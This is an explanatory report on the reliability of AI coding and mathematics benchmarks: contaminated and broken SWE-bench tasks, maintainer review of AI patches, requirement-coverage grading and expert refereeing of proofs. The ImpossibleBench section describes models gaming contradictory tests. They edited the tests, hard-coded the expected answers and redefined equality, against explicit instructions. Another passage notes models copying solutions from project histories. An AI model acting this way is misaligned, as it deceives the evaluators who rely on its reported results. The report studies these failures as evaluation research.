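A model can pass tests that check for something the task description doesn't mention if it has memorized the original fix from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's chain of thought included the fact that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some of the human-written patches. It concluded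 that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro applies the same method to harder tasks. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, compared with 500 in Python alone. Within eight months, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

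In July 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* lists four main kinds of fault:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the code that the prompt doesn't specify.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete patch can pass.
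- Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks that might be faulty, and OpenAI had them reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and searched the project's code to see whether a programmer could work out the missing details. A researcher made the final judgement, and 200 tasks were found to be broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

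The engineers were more likely than the agents to find several faults in one task. The two groups differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The two counts aren't fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automatic analysis after forming a first opinion. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

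A model can still pass some broken tasks. The best model's score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound, so it must have passed at least 105 tasks that they considered broken. Low-coverage tests, which are easy to pass, were the main fault in about 69 tasks, so they can't explain all of these passes. The model must have guessed, inferred or remembered some of the missing requirements.

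Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings from both audits but not its verdict on each task, so other researchers can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate the scores. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements in its tests, checks for leaked solutions and a separate score on any cleaner subset.

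### Adding tests to catch wrong patches

OpenAI's first audit couldn't reveal much about tests that are too loose, because it looked only at problems that o3 often failed. A separate project, SWE-ABS, checked for loose tests in SWE-bench Verified by generating stronger ones from the human patches. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that the stronger tests rejected 2,682 of 14,446 patches (18.6%) that had passed the original ones.

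Some of those rejections are mistakes, because tests built from the human patch can require behavior specific to that patch. Shen and colleagues took 60 Django patches that the stronger tests had rejected and 30 that they had accepted, and checked each verdict against written rules. They reclassified eight of the 60 as correct and three of the 30 as wrong, which left 55 wrong patches. For 32 of the 55, a model that compared the failing test with the issue judged that the issue might not require what the test checked. So the original tests do accept wrong patches, but probably less than 18.6% of the time.

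A benchmark's makers can check for both kinds of error before they release it. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks that working engineers wrote for the benchmark instead of taking them from old pull requests. Each grader must give full marks to the reference solution and none to the unchanged code. Nearly half of the tasks also come with control patches. The grader must accept the patches that solve the problem in a different way and reject those that are lazy or designed to fool it.

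### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

A project's maintainers might send back a patch that passes the tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, and the study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

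The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the models to write any.

Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the issues, for example, its adjusted score would be 50%. The automatic scores needed no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

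The adjusted scores averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than the automatic ones (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these gaps imply average scores of about 58% from the tests and 33% from the maintainers after adjustment. METR says that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

The standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human patches, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 54% to 80%, which would put the average gap between about 15 and 29 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Since pytest had a single reviewer, its larger gap may reflect that person's standards as much as the project.

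METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit suggests the rate is higher on difficult problems, and METR's 31 patches weren't a random sample. If the tests wrongly rejected more patches than METR assumed, the true gap would be smaller.

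### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't properly fix the issue, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

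The gap remains even when nearly mergeable patches count as passes. METR also collected ratings of how close each patch was to something the maintainers could merge, and counted any patch rated above 80% as a pass. About 85% of the human patches passed, but the models' scores were still roughly half of their automatic ones.

The evidence on progress over time is weaker. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that were the best available at their release are included. For scikit-learn, the trend was reversed.

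METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, when they may learn of unwritten requirements. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The reviewers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks.

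The tasks were small as well, with human patches averaging about 17 changed lines. In an earlier trial on tasks averaging more than 500 lines, METR (2025) found that an agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. That trial had only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code.

Maintainers are also fallible graders. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 pull requests that AI agents wrote and maintainers merged, along with 5,044 by people in the same projects. The agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. If 10% of the human pull requests needed one, about 15% of the agents' would. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of task, so the difference may not come from code quality.

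### Results for newer models

No one seems to have published a direct repeat of METR's study with 2026 models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. Maintainers write down in advance what would make them refuse a patch. Tests, automatic checks and model graders then apply those criteria, so the maintainers don't review each patch themselves.

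Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. To check the criteria, they wrote deliberately bad solutions that should fail and unusual but valid ones that should pass. One tool uses a language model to adapt the tests to the names used in a patch. This would avoid the get_annotation problem, provided the model doesn't weaken the tests.

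One task asks for a new function, LOG_WARNING, to print every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's output is correct, so it would pass an ordinary output test. But Opus 4.8 fails the task because the maintainer requires the whole message to go through LOG_WARNING. Otherwise, a later change to the function could affect only the first line. Reviewers raise this kind of objection, though some programmers might consider it too strict for an automatic failure.

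In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score, 34.3%, on the benchmark's main set of 100 tasks. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reported 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 and 45.5% on the new, harder version. Newer models are evidently better at meeting maintainers' standards. But FrontierCode can't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed, because Cognition doesn't report how the same patches would have scored on tests alone.

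### Tests that contradict the instructions

In the cases above, the models were trying to resolve the issue, and the tests misjudged the result. A model can also try to pass the tests instead of resolving the issue. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by altering the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the instructions.

One task is to count the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, only 12 and 18 are divisible by 3 and meet this condition, so the answer is 2. The researchers changed the test to expect 3. In other tasks, they kept the original test and added a second one that expected a different answer for the same input. A program that follows the instructions can't pass either version, so every pass shows that the model ignored the specification.

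The models could read and edit the tests but were told to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop to explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value had been changed. On tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. On short, self-contained programming problems with one changed value, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

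Sometimes the models edited the tests. In other cases they wrote code that checked for the test's input and returned the expected answer, or they redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. A program could pass two contradictory tests by counting how many times the grader had called it and giving a different answer the second time.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models passed contradictory tests. On short problems, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with the strictest. One loose version told the model to pass all the tests, which might excuse its behaviour, but GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85% of the time with another loose version that left this out. Letting a model flag a faulty task and stop also helped. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, it lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%,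 though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

SWE-bench hides its tests from the model, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of GPT-5's ordinary SWE-bench passes were fraudulent. When Zhong and colleagues also hid the tests, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell almost to zero. The models also solved fewer of the original tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to check their work. Letting them read but not edit the tests restored their performance on the original tasks, but they could still write code that recognised a test's input.

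Hidden tests don't prevent every shortcut. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. FrontierCode 1.1 lets models use the internet but gives a run a score of zero if the model looked up the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

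### Do the scores still track progress?

A benchmark with a faulty grader could still show which models are better. If the faults affected every model equally, they would raise or lower all the scores without changing the order. METR doesn't advise against using benchmarks to compare models, and objects only to taking a score of 60% to mean that a model can resolve 60% of real issues.

METR's data only partly support this. METR estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.

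| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first by both the tests and the maintainers' judgments, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks last or joint last. But GPT-5 ranks second by the tests and joint last by the maintainers, who often objected to the quality of its code. METR warns that the estimates are unstable because most tasks are similar in length, so the middle of the order may be partly noise. Even so, the tests don't measure code quality, so they will rank a model too high if its code is unusually poor in quality.

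Memorised solutions can also distort comparisons between older and newer models. If a newer model has seen more of the original patches in training, it can score higher without programming any better. A private set of tasks is then a better guide to its progress.

The same two models lead recent benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first and GPT-6 Astra second on both versions of FrontierCode and on ExpertCrowd-SWE. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Pigott found no statistically significant difference between them, and errors in the tests could easily be larger than a gap of that size. Stricter criteria and larger tasks can change the order of lower-ranked models. SWE-2 ranked third of the six models Cognition compared on FrontierCode 1.1, with 50.0%, and last on version 2.0, with 23.9%.

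## What happens to grading when requirements are long, incomplete or changing?

Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken because the hidden tests enforced requirements that the prompt left out. People often group this problem with others under the heading of "long specifications", but four separate things can make such tasks hard to complete and to grade:

- There are many requirements, so there are many chances to fail.
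- The requirements interact, so meeting one can break another.
- The request omits some of the requirements.
- The requirements change during the work.

A short request can omit a great deal, while a long one can be complete and stable.

### How small failures add up

Suppose a task has 50 requirements and a model meets each one 98% of the time. If the successes are independent, the model meets all 50 with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. To meet them all 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.8% on each.

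Independence means that failing one requirement doesn't change the chance of failing another. In practice, failures often have a common cause. For example, a program that doesn't compile fails every requirement. If all failures were like this, the model would meet all 50 requirements 98% of the time. At the other extreme, every attempt might fail exactly one requirement, with the failures spread evenly across all 50. The model would still meet each requirement 98% of the time, but no attempt would meet all 50.

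*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on writing short texts under 1 to 12 constraints, such as avoiding the letter "e" or writing exactly three paragraphs. A program checked each constraint. With eight constraints, the models met 40.7% of the individual constraints on average but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. Even the strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% at seven constraints. Each added constraint also lowered the success rate on individual constraints by about 8% of its value, so a calculation that assumes a constant 98% rate is too optimistic.

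Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of only 0.067. But if eight independent constraints were each met 40.7% of the time, all eight would be met less than 0.1% of the time, far below the observed 5.7%. Much of the difference probably comes from averaging strong and weak models together. If one model met each constraint 80% of the time and another met none, their average would be 40%, but they would meet all eight 8.4% of the time on average. An evaluator therefore can't reliably calculate how often models meet every constraint from an average across models.

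Models also differ in how much their failures cluster in the same texts. Across all the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B met similar shares of the individual constraints, 42.1% and 46.4%. But Gemini met every constraint in 39.4% of its texts and Llama in 12.4%, because Llama's failures were spread over many more texts.

### All-or-nothing scores and requirement coverage

An all-or-nothing grader passes only work that meets every requirement. Requirement coverage gives credit for the share of requirements met. In the example with 50 requirements, the same model would score 36% under all-or-nothing grading and 98% under requirement coverage.

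Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMAS*, use a weighted form of coverage for ProgSpec, a benchmark of tasks with partly unstated requirements:

Coverage = 100 × (total weight of the requirements met) / (total weight of all requirements)

The request states explicit requirements, which have a weight of 1. Implicit requirements follow directly from the request or from standard knowledge, and have a weight of 2. For example, a request to calculate log(x − 1) with real numbers implies that x must be greater than 1. Latent requirements have a weight of 3, and the model has to discover them by examining the available material or checking its own work. For example, a test in the project's code might show that an empty input must give an empty result.

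Suppose a task has three explicit requirements, one implicit and one latent, for a total weight of 8:

| Requirements met | All-or-nothing | Unweighted coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Pass | 100 | 100 |
| Three explicit, one implicit | Fail | 80 | 62.5 |
| One implicit, one latent | Fail | 40 | 62.5 |

The last answer meets none of the user's explicit requirements, yet it gets the same weighted score as an answer that meets all of them. In ProgSpec's coding tasks, explicit requirements carry only about 7% of the total weight, so a system could fail all of them and still score about 93. These weights suit a study of how well models discover unstated requirements, but a user would probably choose different ones. Experts face the same choice when they assign weights in a rubric.

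Some graders also give credit for partly meeting a requirement. *SWE-Recreation* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding existing software, gives half credit for a partial feature and a quarter for a placeholder. An all-or-nothing score is more useful when a single failure makes the work unusable, as it might in a payment system. Coverage better shows progress on tasks that no model completes.

### Requirements that affect each other

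Some programming requirements are interdependent, meaning that a choice made to meet one limits the ways to meet another. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Requirements Interact*, built CodeSpecWeave-Bench to test requirements of this kind. It has 100 programming tasks with an average of 10.4 requirements each.

One task is to change how the cryptocurrency Skycoin divides "coin hours", which it uses for fees, among the people receiving a payment. If the payment leaves change, half of the hours left after the fee go to the recipients, in proportion to the coins each receives. The rest, including any odd hour, stay with the change. Every recipient must get at least one hour if there are enough. Suppose 9 hours are left, and two recipients are due 99 coins and 1 coin. The recipients' share is 4 hours, which proportional rounding would divide into 4 and 0, but the minimum rule requires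 3 and 1. The program must also keep its old behaviour for payments to a single recipient.

The grader runs tests and passes only solutions that meet every requirement. Since the request states all the requirements, the grade is fair only if the tests match the request. Cai and colleagues reviewed all 100 tasks by hand, including models' patches, and looked for tests that missed a requirement or enforced something the request didn't mention.

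Pass rates ranged from 44% to 74%, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest. These rates don't show that interactions between requirements caused the failures, because a model that met each of 10.4 independent requirements 97% of the time would pass only about 73% of tasks.

Individual failures are better evidence. A task from Hyperledger Iroha, a blockchain project, required adding new signatures to a pending transaction without affecting other copies of the program's state. Qwen3.8-Max's solution passed its own 39 tests. But when the program copied its whole state, both copies referred to the same transaction, so a signature added to one also appeared in the other. Cai and colleagues don't report how many failures came from meeting one requirement in a way that broke another.

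### Vague requests and clarifying questions

People often start with a rough idea and supply the details when someone asks. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models in this situation, using 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages. Each project has a detailed description, averaging 6,764 tokens (words or parts of words), and a vague version averaging 276. A model has to build the project from the vague version, but it can ask up to 16 questions of a simulated user, a second model restricted to prepared answers.

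The grader runs the finished program on test inputs and compares its outputs with those of the original project. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall result, passing 38.2% of individual test cases across all the projects. Depending on the model, only 1 to 13 of the 480 projects passed every case.

The original project's behaviour determines what the tests require. Peng and colleagues consider it fair to test the omitted requirements because a model can recover them by asking. They also had Claude Opus 4.8 build the projects from the full descriptions, and corrected the descriptions or test cases when its failures exposed a mistake. This helps remove impossible tasks, but it doesn't show that a user would care about every detail of the original program.

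On a subset of 50 smaller projects, Peng and colleagues varied how much they disclosed at the start. The full description gave the best results for four of the six models, but scores didn't rise steadily as the request became more detailed. For those four models, the vague request with all the prepared answers added still scored lower than the full description. The scattered answers seem to have been harder to use than one coherent document.

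Asking more questions didn't always help either. GLM-5.1 scored 22.9% when it could ask 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. Across that range, the share of omitted requirements it recovered rose from 57.9% to 71.4%. Giving the model example test cases as files it could run raised its score much more, from 37.4% to 61.8%. It could already get the same examples by asking, and with the files it recovered slightly fewer of the omitted requirements. So a low score on ICAE-Bench can reflect trouble building and checking the program as well as a failure to ask the right questions.

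### Requirements the model has to discover

Models tested on ProgSpec can't ask a user for clarification. Its 270 tasks cover coding, mathematics and questions about documents, and 46.2% of the requirements are latent. One coding request is to add an expiry time for old lock files, which programs use to stop each other from changing the same data. The request doesn't give the option's name, unit or default value, so the model has to look for them in the project's code.

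GPT-5.5 grades each requirement separately. For coding tasks, it judges a written plan without running any code. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, scored 38.3 on its own and 44.7 within RepoMAS, a system of several agents that revises its list of requirements as it goes. GPT-5.5 scored 92.1 without RepoMAS, so the low scores are weak evidence about current models. But GPT-5.5 was grading its own answers and may have scored them too high.

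Three graduate students kept only the requirements that the task's material or further analysis could support. Five other students then reviewed 500 of these requirements and judged 95.4% valid.

Errors in the requirements add up the same way as errors in the answers. ProgSpec averages 5.7 requirements per task, so if the remaining 4.6% of requirements are invalid and spread independently, about 24% of the tasks contain at least one invalid requirement. An all-or-nothing grader could fail a correct answer on any of those tasks, while coverage would deduct only part of the score.

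### Requirements that arrive in stages

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, introduced FeatureLoop, which has 61 tasks, each with two to eight stages. In one task, the user asks for a drawing program to have a menu for creating connected shapes, and later asks for the connecting arrows to follow when someone drags a shape. At each stage, tests check the new behaviour, everything the user requested earlier and the features the program already had. A model succeeds only if all of these work at the end.

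The researchers gave 12 models the same tasks in three ways:

| How the user gave the requirements | Average success | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| In stages, with reports of failures | 64.1% | 72.1% |

Models did worst when they had all the requirements from the start, but the staged versions gave them more turns to work on the program. The evaluator also ran the tests before each later request and left out anything that already worked, so the model learned what was still missing. The experiment doesn't separate these advantages from the benefit of receiving the requirements gradually.

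Reporting failures often wasn't enough to get them fixed. Only 15.4% of the stages that failed at first were fully correct after up to two rounds of correction. New work also broke things that had worked before, with 11.4% of previously passing requirements failing a later check.

The final tests are fair in that the user has disclosed every requirement by then. Human reviewers also checked that each stage's tests followed from the requested behaviour. The researchers classified the 147 later requirements by whether a model could have anticipated them. Earlier requests pointed towards 42, but only 16 were clear enough to build early at low risk. Another 85 depended on a new direction or on information that wasn't yet available. Testing for most of these requirements after the first request would therefore have been unfair. AI agents made the initial classifications, and one of the researchers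 reviewed them all.

FeatureLoop only adds requirements, but real users also replace or withdraw them. *SpecPath* (2026) gives models the same final requirements through different histories, some with changes and cancellations. It recommends reporting how often a model meets a clearly stated requirement and, when it does, how often it still meets that requirement after receiving it in a more complicated way.

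### Length and completeness

A long description can be as easy to follow as a short one. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) asked a model to report five settings that it could learn only from a description. The model got as many right as the description included, whether that was one, three or five. It scored perfectly with both a 38-word and a 664-word description of the same five settings. Length still made no difference in a harder test with 28 settings, many with similar names, surrounded by filler.

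These results are consistent with Vasileva's, because the extra words in the long description didn't add any requirements. But looking up a setting is much easier than writing a program that satisfies many conditions. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) tested models on 10 to 160 rules and found that they followed instructions less well as the number of rules or the input length increased. Completeness seems to matter more than length for short lookups, but length can still matter on more demanding tasks.

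A complete description also helps only if the model can't get the information elsewhere. When Arman and Molybog withheld a source file, a good description raised the average share of tests passed from 8% to 71%. When the model could read the file, the description gave no benefit on real software issues.

### Why the tests become harder to write

More requirements mean more tests, and the number of possible interactions between requirements grows even faster. Ten requirements form 45 pairs, and 50 form 1,225. The two requirements in most pairs may not affect each other, but someone has to work out which pairs interact.

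Cai and colleagues had a model review 3,067 candidate tasks for CodeSpecWeave, and it found faulty tests in 73.9% of them. About 60% of the candidates had tests that accepted wrong solutions, 23% had tests that rejected correct ones, and some had both faults. The model may have made mistakes, but the researchers considered the problem serious enough to discard most candidates. In one batch, they approved 766 of 14,905 tasks.

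Even a single requirement can be hard to test. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 291 individual requirements from real projects, each with a reference program. The agents had to write checks that reject a faulty program and accept correct alternatives. None succeeded on more than 63% of the tasks. The faulty programs were difficult cases that had already passed the projects' own tests, so agents might do better with more obvious faults.

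The agents usually detected the faulty program, but they also often rejected correct ones because they had copied details of the reference program into their checks. When the researchers secretly replaced the reference with a program that broke the requirement, the agents' success rates fell by 19 to 31 percentage points.

Longer specifications also take longer to audit. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a 926-word specification for a coding agent that an engineer can read in under five minutes. At that pace, the 34,900-word specification Monperrus compares it with could take about three hours. A reader would also have to notice contradictions between distant sections, and some of these contradictions might appear only in complex situations.

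### Fair hidden requirements and ambiguous requests

Benchmarks usually hide their tests so that models can't write code just to pass them. *Relic* (2026) proposes that a benchmark can fairly hide test cases but not requirements. For example, if a specification requires a program to read any valid JSON or CSV file, it is fair to test the program on a JSON file the model has never seen, but unfair to require it to read YAML as well.

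The rule is harder to apply to requirements that a request only implies. *OCTAVE* (2026), a benchmark for making browser games, gives each task six public requirements and four hidden ones. The hidden ones must follow from the published design without introducing unrelated systems, but people can disagree about what a design implies. For example, one ProgSpec request asks a program to reject text that doesn't contain a complete calendar date. RepoMAS treats "yesterday" as acceptable because the existing code can turn it into a valid date, but a programmer could reasonably reject it because it contains no date.

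*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, treats such cases as faults in the prompt. If the prompt doesn't make clear whether a behaviour is required, failing a test for it doesn't show that the solution is wrong. Monperrus suggests finding ambiguities by having two engineers or models write programs from the same specification and comparing the results. If the programs visibly behave differently, the specification should be clarified on that point. Like TiCoder, though, this method misses any misreading that both engineers or models share.

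When a request remains ambiguous, there may be no single correct output. If a program is asked to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a grader could accept both [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one 2, and [1, 3, 4], which keeps none. But the grader would also need to compare results across tests to check that the program follows the same reading each time. Otherwise, it would pass a program that kept one copy of each repeated number in some lists and removed every copy in others.

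A benchmark can instead remove the ambiguity by fixing each requirement and its acceptance criteria before the evaluation. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this for personal requirements that simulated users reveal during the work, such as a shop owner's need for a solution that doesn't involve installing software. A user's general style or personality is not a hidden criterion. The best model completed the original task and met the personal requirements in 48% of cases.

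*Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual coding benchmark, tests only behaviour that a model can infer from the instructions, the data or common knowledge in the relevant country. One task involves German value-added tax, which has too many legal exceptions for any general solution to cover, so the task specifies a version of the law and a list of products, and the tests stay within them. The benchmark excludes tasks for which such limits can't be set.

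## How far do human experts agree when they are the graders?

A benchmark limited to tasks with precisely specified requirements would exclude a lot of professional work. No test suite can determine whether a new proof in ordinary language is convincing or whether an architect's drawing is good enough to deliver. Evaluators usually rely on people in the field, who already make these decisions as referees, editors or clients.

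Expert graders need to know the particular subject, and they shouldn't know whose work they are judging. They also need a scale that defines each grade and a way to settle disagreements.

### Ten unpublished problems

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems from current research. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a round that ran from March to June 2026. Mathematicians contributed problems they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. They also wrote down in advance how hard each problem had been, and their estimates ranged from a few hours to several months. Gilbert recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the contributors prepared about 20 candidate problems.

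A specialist refereed each human proof. The contributors then tested several public models on the problems, using a service that kept no record of the problems. They dropped one candidate because a model reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a reference that made it easy. The models solved none of the final ten, so the set was harder for them than a random sample of research problems would be.

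The organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Each had 24 hours to answer all ten problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given one prompt per problem. The others were harnesses, meaning software that calls one or more models many times and checks their work: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton.

### What counted as a pass

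The organisers recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, from names that the problems' authors had suggested. They replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and brought the referees together at Harvard for two days. Two or three referees rated each solution on a four-point scale:

- **Essentially flawless:** any objections are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors that are easy to correct.
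- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but fixing the proof would take significant effort.
- **Reject:** it isn't clear that anyone could rescue the strategy.

The top two ratings counted as passes. When a referee was unsure whether a gap was minor or major, the organisers asked whether the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without checking the correction. An editorial board then read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict.

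| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Random differential equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
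| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passes** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |
| **Cost of running the system** | **$3,186** | **$4,799** | **$117** | **about $1,014** |

At least one system solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil gave no answer to Problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service, and technical faults also disrupted Momus.

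A pass meant the mathematics was correct, not that a journal would publish the paper. The organisers told referees not to rate a correct, comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. On Problem 2, ProofCouncil adapted a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, and copied some of its terminology and labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues think a journal would probably have immediately rejected a submission like this from a human.

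Some errors needed a specialist to find them. On Problem 5, ChatGPT cited a result as if it held at every point, when it holds only at *almost* every point. That gap was the main difficulty of the problem, and a non-expert would probably have missed it. The error on Problem 4 was easier to find. ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper that contains no such theorem, which anyone could have discovered by looking up the paper.

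### Where the referees disagreed

The referees mostly agreed, and no disagreement described in the editors' summaries affected whether a solution passed. For example, one referee rated ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 1 essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions, but both thought the proof was correct.

On Problem 8, the referees agreed that ProofCouncil's proof was flawed because it relied on a claim that wasn't in the literature. They thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They disagreed only about whether an answer with that kind of gap deserved "major revisions" or "reject".

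The referees' judgements weren't fully independent, because they could ask each other mathematical questions. They also knew that all the solutions came from AI systems. Since the organisers didn't mix in any human proofs, we can't tell whether the referees would have judged those as strictly. METR's study did include such a control, and its maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their projects had already merged.

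On a ten-problem test, one borderline decision changes a score by ten percentage points. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system a score of "six or seven" because some answers were close to the threshold. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) ranked UCLA's system above ChatGPT, although each had five passes.

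### The rounds before and after

The first batch, in February 2026, had far fewer controls. The organisers published ten problems, let anyone work on them for a week with any AI system, and then released the solutions. They didn't grade the answers. Mathematicians discussed them on a message board instead. According to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some answers were nearly impossible to check, and it could be hard to tell how much a person had helped. For the second batch, the organisers therefore ran the systems themselves and assigned referees to every answer.

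Models have improved since June. In October, First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third batch, with ten new problems whose human proofs were up to 12 pages long. ProofCouncil, now using newer models, solved nine and cost $1,888 to run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own and cost $36. A system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none.

The referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof with poor citations no longer had to get the same grade as one with a small error. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

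*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. A system that submitted nothing got 0. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting raises the expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong. Siege, a system from Anthropic, submitted answers to five problems and got three right.

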